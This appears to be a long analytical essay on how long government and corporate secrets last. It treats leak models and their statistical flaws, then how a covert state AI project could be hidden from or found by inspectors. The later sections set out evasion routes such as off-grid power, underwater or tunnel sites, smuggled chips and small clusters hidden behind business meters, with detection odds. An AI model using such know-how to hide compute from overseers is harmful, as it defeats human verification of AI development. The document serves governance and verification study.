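It is hard to turn suspicion into proof with more evidence of the same kind. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a site is a weapons plant, then see a sign that is four times more likely to appear if the site is a weapons plant than if it is not. The chance rises to about 17 percent. A second sign of equal strength raises it to about 46 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. If the first sign came from an intelligence agency and the second is an exile group repeating what the agency told it, the chance should stay at about 17 percent, however many newspapers print the claim.

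Rivals can also learn of a secret program before overseers do. As with the atomic bomb and the strikes on Cambodia, foreigners knew about German rearmament before many German voters did. Rivals search for secrets, but overseers mostly wait for someone to report them. A rival who finds a secret has little reason to tell the overseers.

Acting on proof may be the hardest step, because it depends on what an overseer is willing to risk. Scheidemann's evidence helped bring down a German government, but he could not make the next one stop rearming. Britain and France could have kept their inspectors in Germany but chose not to. The United States and its allies made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq on a suspicion that inspectors were disproving.

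### Why governments keep the secrets they discover

A government that publishes its evidence of a secret program may reveal how it obtained that evidence. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. Other states hold back because they need the violator's cooperation, as Britain and the United States needed Gorbachev's.

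Publicizing a violation can also lead other countries to commit their own. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet protection, and that countries farther away would lose confidence in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. American officials treated South Korea differently after discovering its nuclear weapons program in 1975. They expected pressure to work there, so they had good reason to tell other governments.

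A government that discovers a secret violation is most tempted to stay silent when the violator will not stop and others might follow. But other states then learn not to take silence as a sign of compliance, which weakens the treaty that the secrecy was meant to protect. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation could act on intelligence without publishing it, if it were equipped to keep it secret. The IAEA's early briefing on Natanz suggests that this can work, but governments may share their evidence too late, as they did with Syria's reactor.

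## How long large secrets last

The IAEA received the evidence about Syria's reactor seven months after Israel bombed it. Other overseers have waited decades. The table below shows how many years after a program's start a foreign government, an overseer and the public each learned of it. An overseer counts as having learned of a program once it knew what the program was for. A dash means no firm date is available.

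| Secret and start | Foreign government knew | Overseer properly told | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament in the Soviet Union, 1922 | 4 or less | 4 | 4 |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, 1939 | 3 (Moscow) | 38 at most | 35 |
| Manhattan Project, October 1941 | Under 1 | 2.3 (three leaders), 3.8 (most members) | 3.8 |
| British bomb, January 1947 | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Dimona, about 1955 | 5 (reactor), 14 (bomb) | Never officially | 31 (bomb) |
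| Corona spy satellites, February 1958 | 4 at most | – | 20 (spy satellites in general), 37 (Corona) |
| Bombing of Cambodia, March 1969 | At once | 4.3 | 0.2 (press report), 4.3 (proof) |
| Expanded Soviet biological weapons program, late 1971 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Chevaline, 1973 | – | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| F-117, November 1978 | – | While still secret (a few members) | 10 |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1989 | – | 3 | 4 |
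| Volkswagen's software, November 2006 | – | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Uber's Greyball in Portland, December 2014 | – | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In thirteen famous cases, the median delay before the public knew was between six and seven years, and delays ranged from 16 months to 37 years. These cases are not enough to support a more precise estimate.

Overseers' right to know gave them little advantage over the public. In eight of the thirteen cases, they learned a program's purpose at most weeks before newspaper readers did. Foreign governments did better, with at least one knowing before the public in all seven cases that have a date. The cases marked with a dash may include some in which no foreign government ever found out, so the true record is probably less one-sided.

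Governments revealed six of these secrets themselves, by announcing the program or letting others write about it. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for 3.8 years, until the United States used the bomb, and nobody knows how much longer the secret would otherwise have lasted.

The figures also depend on what counts as the secret. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes two historians who date the American "discovery" of Dimona to late 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly committed to the project. Spy planes had photographed the construction in 1958, but the CIA's first special estimate on the site came on 8 December 1960. The estimate stated as fact that Israel was building a reactor but left its purpose uncertain, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. Newspapers reported the reactor that month. If the reactor was the secret,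 the public waited five years instead of 31, and the median for the table falls to about five.

A secret often has to last only until the work is finished. The philosopher David Coady makes this point, and Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) develops it. The Air Force had a combat-ready F-117 squadron five years before it admitted the aircraft existed. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the 1967 war, according to Bunk, a history website, about two years before American officials concluded that it had a weapon. States that hid sites from nuclear inspectors have been less successful. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds that in every such case, outsiders discovered the weapons program or the government abandoned it before it produced a bomb.

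### Bletchley Park

More than 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British centre that read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine during the Second World War. British commanders took care to give the Germans another explanation for each success. Before attacking supply ships bound for North Africa, they sent an aircraft or submarine to find the ships where those on board would see it. They also sent patrols to other areas, so their own crews would not wonder why a single search always found the ships.

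Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, became suspicious when a British destroyer appeared at a tiny Caribbean island where three of them were meeting. He ordered a review, which concluded that Enigma was not to blame. The Soviets were better informed because John Cairncross, who had passed on the British uranium reports, moved to Bletchley in 1942 and gave decrypted messages to his Soviet contact.

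Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret for 29 years after the war. Other countries went on using similar machines, which may have given Britain a reason to keep quiet. Books published in Poland in 1967 and France in 1973 described the earlier Polish success against Enigma, but British secrecy continued. In 1974 the government let a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, publish his account.

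Former codebreakers could not speak freely even after wartime records were released. In January 1978 Foreign Secretary David Owen told Parliament that the release had led former staff to ask where they now stood, according to Hansard (1978). Owen was then one of four ministers keeping Chevaline secret from Parliament. Nearly two years later Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said that former codebreakers still could not disclose more than the released records contained, according to Hansard (1979).

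### Corona

President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite program, in February 1958. The Air Force disguised the launches as a scientific program called Discoverer, according to CIA's *CORONA* (2015). The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of spy flights had.

*Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson 2007) collects the internal arguments about how much to admit. *Aviation Week* ran an article on military satellites four months after the approval, and a CIA official reassured his superiors that it mixed "a few primary facts" with speculation. By April 1962 the agency was assessing what Moscow knew, using Soviet officials' statements, the Soviet press and what Soviet observers could learn by tracking the satellites.

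American officials feared that a public admission would push Moscow to do more than protest. In March 1962 the Pentagon classified details of every military space program, because protecting only some of them would draw attention to the sensitive ones. A defence official complained that, under the rules, the people who would interpret pictures from a new Corona camera could not learn about the camera in advance.

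The government declassified the fact that it used spy satellites in 1978, but it kept the Corona satellite program classified until February 1995, almost 23 years after the last flight listed in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Corona Facts*. By then the secrecy could hardly have been protecting the program from Moscow.

### A formula for exposure

People often say that large secrets cannot last because somebody always talks. Grimes (2016) tried to quantify this idea in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in *PLOS ONE*. The paper addressed beliefs such as the claim that the moon landing was faked.

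Suppose that $N$ people know a secret and each has a chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one does not is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, a standard model for rare events that happen independently. The chance of exposure by year $t$ is then

$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}.$$

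He estimated $p$ from three American scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance program in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, exposed unsound forensic work at the bureau.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
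| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee, from 1947 | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics, from 1992 | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, then solved for $p$. He used the lowest result in his main calculations to be generous to the conspirators. The figures in the third column below use that result, rounded to 0.000004.

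| People who know | Years | Grimes's formula | If yearly chances simply accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3 | 68% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 82% | 83% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The last column uses $1-(1-p)^{Nt}$, which follows more directly from the assumption about individuals. The two formulas differ because Grimes uses a probability as a rate. A probability cannot exceed 1, so under his formula the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95 percent, however many people know the secret. This is why he estimates that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people could last as long as 3.68 years.

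Readers found a different mistake in how Grimes modelled groups that shrink as members die or leave. His formula treated the people left at year $t$ as if there had never been more. In an example from the online magazine Little Atoms, 5,000 conspirators fall to 2,500 after ten years, and the formula gives the risk for a group that had been 2,500 all along. Some of his risk curves therefore fell with time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. The economist Richard Tol pointed out in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had already published models with changing risks in 1972.

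Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over the whole period instead:

$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-\int_0^t \left(1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right)\,ds}.$$

All the curves in the corrected paper now rise. For a one-off event whose participants gradually die, the risk passes 5 percent within ten years with about 1,328 participants. The original figure was about 650, with no ten-year limit. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

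### Who counts as knowing

The number of people is a bigger problem than the algebra. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, although he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about it. Overstating $N$ makes $p$ too small by about the same factor. The two errors roughly cancel if someone applying $p$ to another organisation also counts its entire staff, but not if they count only the people who know the secret.

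The 300-person result is therefore misleading. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, the same six years would imply a $p$ of about 0.0004, and a secret shared by 300 people would have a 29 percent chance of coming out within three years, rather than 0.4 percent. A secret is still less likely to come out when fewer people know it, including when AI systems replace staff, but Grimes's data cannot show how much less likely.

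The Manhattan Project has the same problem. Of its 120,000 workers, perhaps only 1,200 knew the goal. With $p$ at 0.000004, those 1,200 people would have had a 1.4 percent chance of exposing it in three years. At least four people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow. Four spies among 1,200 people over three years is one for every 900 person-years, nearly 300 times Grimes's rate. They told a rival and not the public, so anyone estimating $p$ has to specify who receives the secret.

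Bletchley Park is a useful check on the top of Grimes's range. For 10,000 people over 35 years, his lowest $p$ gives a 75 percent chance of exposure, so the codebreakers' silence was lucky but not astonishing. His highest $p$ would have made their silence practically impossible. Either most of the staff knew too little to expose the secret, or they were far more discreet than the FBI's critics.

### One leak is often not enough

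Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends a secret, but Hagen shows that this was false even in Grimes's own cases. The AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also raised concerns. Their disclosures did not establish the scale of the surveillance, but Snowden's documents did. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded in exposing the Tuskegee study. A group of Black professionals also sent an editorial about the study to two leading newspapers, and nothing happened. Doctors had been publishing results from the study in medical journals all along.

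Hagen is defending conspiracy theories against blanket dismissal, and his suggestion that a moon-landing hoax might have needed only a few hundred informed people is hard to believe. But his criticism of the data is sound, because three cases this different are a poor basis for a general rate.

People also do not decide independently whether to leak. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, and one person's disclosure can encourage or frighten others. If this makes leaks cluster, more secrets will stay hidden than the formula predicts for the same average number of leaks.

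Omitting physical signatures has the opposite effect. Grimes's formula counts only exposure by insiders, so it understates the risk of discovery for a program that needs reactors or large buildings. It suits a hidden stockpile better. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, consider human sources the surest way to find such a stockpile, because storing weapons takes few people and little activity.

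Finding a program is also easier than understanding it. An analysis in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that intelligence agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programs less accurately. Since the 1960s, they had underestimated countries' progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. A large staff may make a program's existence harder to hide even as the program's complexity keeps outsiders from learning the details.

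### The secrets nobody has found

No list of exposed secrets includes those that are still secret. This makes the average lifetime look too short and $p$ look too high.

Suppose 100 secret programs begin in the same year and each has a 3 percent chance of exposure every year. On average, they will stay secret for 33 years. After 20 years, about 46 have been exposed. A historian who knows only about those 46 will find that they stayed secret for an average of 9.5 years. This average is too low because it leaves out the 54 programs that are still secret.

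Statisticians call this right censoring, meaning that an event after the end of the observation period goes unseen. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) sets out a model in which hidden units reveal themselves at a constant rate $\lambda$. On average, observers see a share $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the units within $T$ years. If they have seen $n$, they can estimate the total as

$$\hat N = \frac{n}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}.$$

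For secret programs, though, $\lambda$ is what historians are trying to find out, and they have only the exposed cases to estimate it from.

Grimes accepted that using exposed cases might bias his estimate, but thought his generous assumptions more than offset this. Hagen replied that nobody can know how many secrets have survived. The bias in the table of thirteen programs is harder to judge, because the table includes Bletchley Park and Corona partly for how long they lasted, and leaves out minor secrets that failed within weeks.

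A better estimate needs an event that opens many organisations to scrutiny, whether or not anyone suspected them. The collapse of Arthur Andersen was such an event for corporate fraud, and it suggested that outsiders normally catch about a third of it. No comparable estimate seems to exist for government programs. The fall of a government can open its files, but Russia's military biological institutes stayed closed after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

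### Are secrets getting shorter?

Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Leakers can publish online without persuading a newspaper, and agencies depend on technical staff who often dislike secrecy. Surveillance now also involves breaking into commercial systems, whose owners may notice. Aldrich and Moran, in *Delayed Disclosure*, also attribute a decline in government secrecy largely to technology.

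These reasons are plausible, but neither argument measures the half-life. Recent examples can also mislead, because a program that began in 2010 and is public by 2026 stayed secret for at most 16 years, while one that began in 1958 could have stayed secret for decades longer. A list of exposed programs would show shorter lifetimes for recent ones even if programs were staying secret as long as before. A fair test would compare the share of programs in each period that were exposed within ten years of starting, which requires counting the programs that nobody has found.

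## Hiding and detecting a state AI project

No government has admitted to building an advanced AI system in secret, so nobody can measure how long such a project would stay hidden. The evidence comes instead from researchers who estimate the size of ordinary AI data centres, utilities that hunt for stolen power, and inspection proposals that no country has adopted.

### What a large AI project must obtain

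A large project needs specialised chips, electric power, buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and people who know how to train models. Analysts count the chips in *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating AI data centre as of September 2026, has 946 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips and puts its cost at $35.8 billion. By November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed Colossus 2 with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

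Epoch AI's analysts start from announcements, permits and news reports, then estimate a site's power from the number of chips or the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures. *Satellite explorer* includes a June 2026 check on the Colossus 2 data center. An estimate that drew on a company filing came to at least 830 megawatts, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 and the power supply about 900. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so Colossus 2 probably has between 680 and 1,320 megawatts. But the company was describing the site to investors, and a government hiding a project would not publish a similar filing.

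At this scale, an AI project is much easier to detect than the weapons programs in earlier sections. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs roughly 100 kilowatts, about as much as 60 H100 chips and their cooling use.

| | Largest AI data centres | Small centrifuge plant | Biological weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce supplies | Advanced chips from a few factories | Uranium, special steel, magnets and motors | Few, since hospitals and vaccine makers use similar ones |
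| Power | Hundreds of megawatts | About 0.1 megawatts | Similar to a civilian laboratory |
| View from above | Rows of cooling units, substations, sometimes turbines | Can pass for a warehouse | Can pass for a drug plant |
| Trace after removal | Empty halls and wiring | Uranium particles | Sometimes microbes, which may have a lawful use |

The advantage disappears as the project shrinks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. Chips also leave no residue when they are removed, unlike the uranium that left particles in Iran's renovated workshop.

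The specialists who work on a secret project can also reveal it. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when some of them stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. But Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to watch and fewer who might leak information.

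### The case that inspectors could find it

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that because so few companies are involved, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A cheating government would then have to rely on chips it had acquired before the agreement.

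Those older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only about 15 percent of them in specific data centres. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Tracing chips to an owner is less useful, though, if that owner is the government under suspicion.

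The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI and has drafted a treaty to that end. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), would require governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think inspectors could locate the large ones within days or weeks. They concede that showing a country had no secret project using undeclared chips would be a significant challenge.

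Scher suggests looking for a hidden state AI project through rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for their families, interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections. Some of these have precedents. American securities regulators have paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded one, perhaps for the same reason that the IAEA almost never demanded special inspections.

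A researcher on MIRI's governance team has guessed that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would still escape, while acknowledging that nobody knows. The range has no calculation behind it. If each H100-equivalent performs about $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about a day and a half. The upper end would be nearly half of Colossus 2. The researcher expected the hidden stock to shrink as chips wore out.

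Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are similarly optimistic in Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI. They estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario. They also calculate that a hidden project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that figure gives little indication of how soon anyone would find the project.

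In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach the more qualified conclusion that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard, for example by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites. But their proposals focus on how a government could prove what its known chips are doing, rather than on how others could find chips it has hidden.

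### How a government might hide it

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. With 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. With 100, it fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on this one analysis. The threshold also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide, and they could not rule out that a government could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

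A state hiding an AI project might start by keeping it off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which the type of reactor used in aircraft carriers could supply. The state could also put the site underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 chips, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because the hardware needs such frequent repairs. A mine or tunnel would make repairs easier, but the state would have to disguise the digging. Satellite images might reveal the digging but not its purpose, as happened at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect suppliers' records, images and inspections to help,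 but think a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to detect with these methods.

Hoarding chips is less speculative, because smugglers have already evaded US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The median is higher than the top of the MIRI researcher's range, but the two figures measure different things, since China could declare smuggled chips under a treaty. The export controls also did not let inspectors into Chinese data centres. Still, sellers and American officials evidently did not stop buyers from acquiring chips on this scale.

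A country that makes its own chips has less need to smuggle them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Foreign sales records don't help much in counting these chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. But Horinger appears to need about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, so a hidden site using these chips would be easier to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be so large and complex.

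Some useful research needs few chips. Scher cites a count by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project could invent methods in an office but would need far more chips to find out which were worth using.

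### Estimates of the chance of detection

A few papers from 2026 quantify detection. The most useful, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), calculates how many inspections American authorities would need to catch a secret training run spread over many small sites. Each site in such a run trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the chips do not have to be in one building.

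A site with 16 H100 chips uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, the same as 20 American households, and it does so day and night. Most businesses use much less at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had demand nearly as steady as an AI site's. Parshall concludes that a site with its own meter would be easy to spot, so a careful evader would hide it behind the meter of a bigger business. If that business has to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, about 235,000 American sites would qualify.

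Suppose that $k$ hidden sites are scattered among $N$ possible hosts, and that inspectors visit $n$ of the hosts at random. The chance that they find at least one is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k.$$

Parshall estimates that a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need about 131 such sites to finish within two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one in that time, inspectors would have to visit about 2.3 percent of the hosts, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, the federal workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

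| Operations in the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if the sites may hide in much larger hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| $10^{26}$ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| $10^{27}$ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

A state evading inspection gains little by hurrying. Finishing in half the time takes twice as many sites, but inspectors have time for only half as many visits, so the chance of detection hardly changes. Better algorithms would weaken inspections more. If the same model could be trained with a tenth of the computing, the state would need a tenth of the sites, and inspectors would have to make about nine times as many visits for the same chance of detection.

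Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The provincial utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power entering each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded. Some theft remained, however, so inspectors using this method to look for a single secret AI project could still miss it.

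Parshall's results assume that the utilities' data are honest and that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit, and they leave out sites that generate their own power. These assumptions suit a company or criminal group hiding from the American government, but not a government that controls both the grid and the inspectors' itinerary. The two-year figure is a target that Parshall chose because better hardware and methods would overtake a slower run, not a forecast of how long a secret project would last.

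In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study how to tell from a known data centre's power use whether it is training a model. The best disguise they found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Power monitoring could therefore help inspectors catch a false declaration, but it cannot help them find a building that nobody has declared.

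MIRI changed its draft treaty to counter secret training across scattered sites. Under *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), governments would also have to register clusters with more than a set amount of memory. Each unregistered site could then hold only a smaller model, so a secret frontier run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician might report what was going on. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if scattered training keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

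### Inspections that give secrets away

Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control applies fairly strongly to AI, because the same chips can run a shopping assistant or plan an air campaign. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing may also see a model's internal settings, which a rival could copy, or learn how an army uses the model. Harack and colleagues call this the tradeoff between transparency and security. They propose installing monitoring hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre, which both sides have checked, to analyse the monitoring data without revealing the underlying secrets to either side.

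In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of catching a cheat without much worsening the inspected state's prospects in a war. But the hardware does not exist at the necessary scale, and it could monitor only registered chips. To look for unregistered ones, inspectors would have to enter tunnels, military bases and power stations, where they could learn much that has nothing to do with AI. An enemy could also use a list of a country's data centres to choose targets, as Iranian officials would point out. Inspections may be less dangerous for the United States and China than they were for Iraq or Iran, because American and Chinese nuclear weapons would deter an invasion whatever inspectors learned about the two countries' computers.

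### What the public knows about classified AI programs

The American government's public budget documents do not show how much it spends on classified AI, or how much, if any, of the $58.7 billion requested for classified military research in fiscal 2027 would go to it. The Pentagon does disclose some of its AI work. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

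In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a much larger program, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. One commissioner, Mike Kuiken, said it would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how the government could set up and secure such a project. In November 2025 President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a new Energy Department program for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project, but the program is public.

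The size of such a project determines whether it could be hidden in the budget. The classified research line grew by more than $23 billion between 2025 and the 2027 request, so Kuiken's project would easily fit inside it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a project that combines existing American chips with about $230 billion of new hardware a year, for a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents. The new hardware alone would cost nearly four times the whole classified research line, and appropriators would ask about it even if the budget used a phrase like "expediting production". The data centres would also be hard to miss, since the project would have 24 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

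The public knows even less about China, which publishes little more than a total for its defence spending. Its legislature does not act as an independent check on the leadership. The Washington Times described a report by the private intelligence company Strider and a Washington research group on the military ambitions behind Chinese data centres, including an undersea one off Hainan. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, suggests that command bunkers at a huge military complex near the capital might conceal a data centre. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government with a covert program would hide the evidence, which is true but would apply equally to any large building site in China.

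Kuiken told an audience in Washington that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain". Soviet generals seem to have made a similar assumption about American biological weapons after 1969, and they used it to justify a real program of their own.

### What the law would tell legislators

If the Pentagon started a secret AI project, some members of Congress would learn its cost from reports required by law, but probably not what its models could do. The annual reports that section 119 requires on special access programs give a short description, milestones and costs. These reports work fairly well for a bomber, because the Air Force specifies what it wants before paying for it. But developers often learn what an AI model can do only by testing it after training, and section 119 does not require test results.

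A surprising result would not clearly oblige anyone to warn Congress either. The 30-day notice applies when the Pentagon starts a program, so on a literal reading officials could train a far more capable model inside an existing program without sending a new notice. Intelligence agencies have a broader duty to keep their committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, which could cover a dangerous new capability, but officials would decide whether it was significant enough to mention. If the Secretary waived normal reporting, at most twelve members would receive the withheld details, and they might have no more technical help than Senator Rockefeller had in 2003.

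Costs are also a poor measure of capabilities. If a better algorithm doubled what a project could do with its existing chips, the budget would not change, and a committee that saw only costs and milestones would find nothing to question.

One remedy would be to put overseers inside the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this as a precedent for placing international auditors in AI organisations under a treaty. Although Section 119 does not require it, Congress could place its own cleared specialists in a secret AI project and have them report what the models did in tests.

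## What AI companies know that regulators, boards and the public do not

No American law puts overseers inside an AI project, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, voluntarily let outside evaluators into theirs. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators could publish. Otherwise, most of what regulators, directors and the public know about the newest models is what the companies choose to tell them.

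### Confidentiality and concealment

Much of what AI companies withhold is ordinary commercial information that no overseer is entitled to see. Concealment, by contrast, misleads overseers about something they have a right to know, as Volkswagen did about its engines and Theranos did about its blood tests.

Secrecy about training data has mostly been ordinary confidentiality. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired the data for two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said only that the data came from the public internet, business partners, users and people it hired. Readers could see that this description was vague, and competitors would have wanted the details.

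Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models is a harder case. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

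Anthropic gave the private version to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

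The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the number was. It would be hard to call this concealment, since the company gave the fuller version to an evaluator that was free to point out the difference, but the public learned of it about three months late.

### Models that only the company uses

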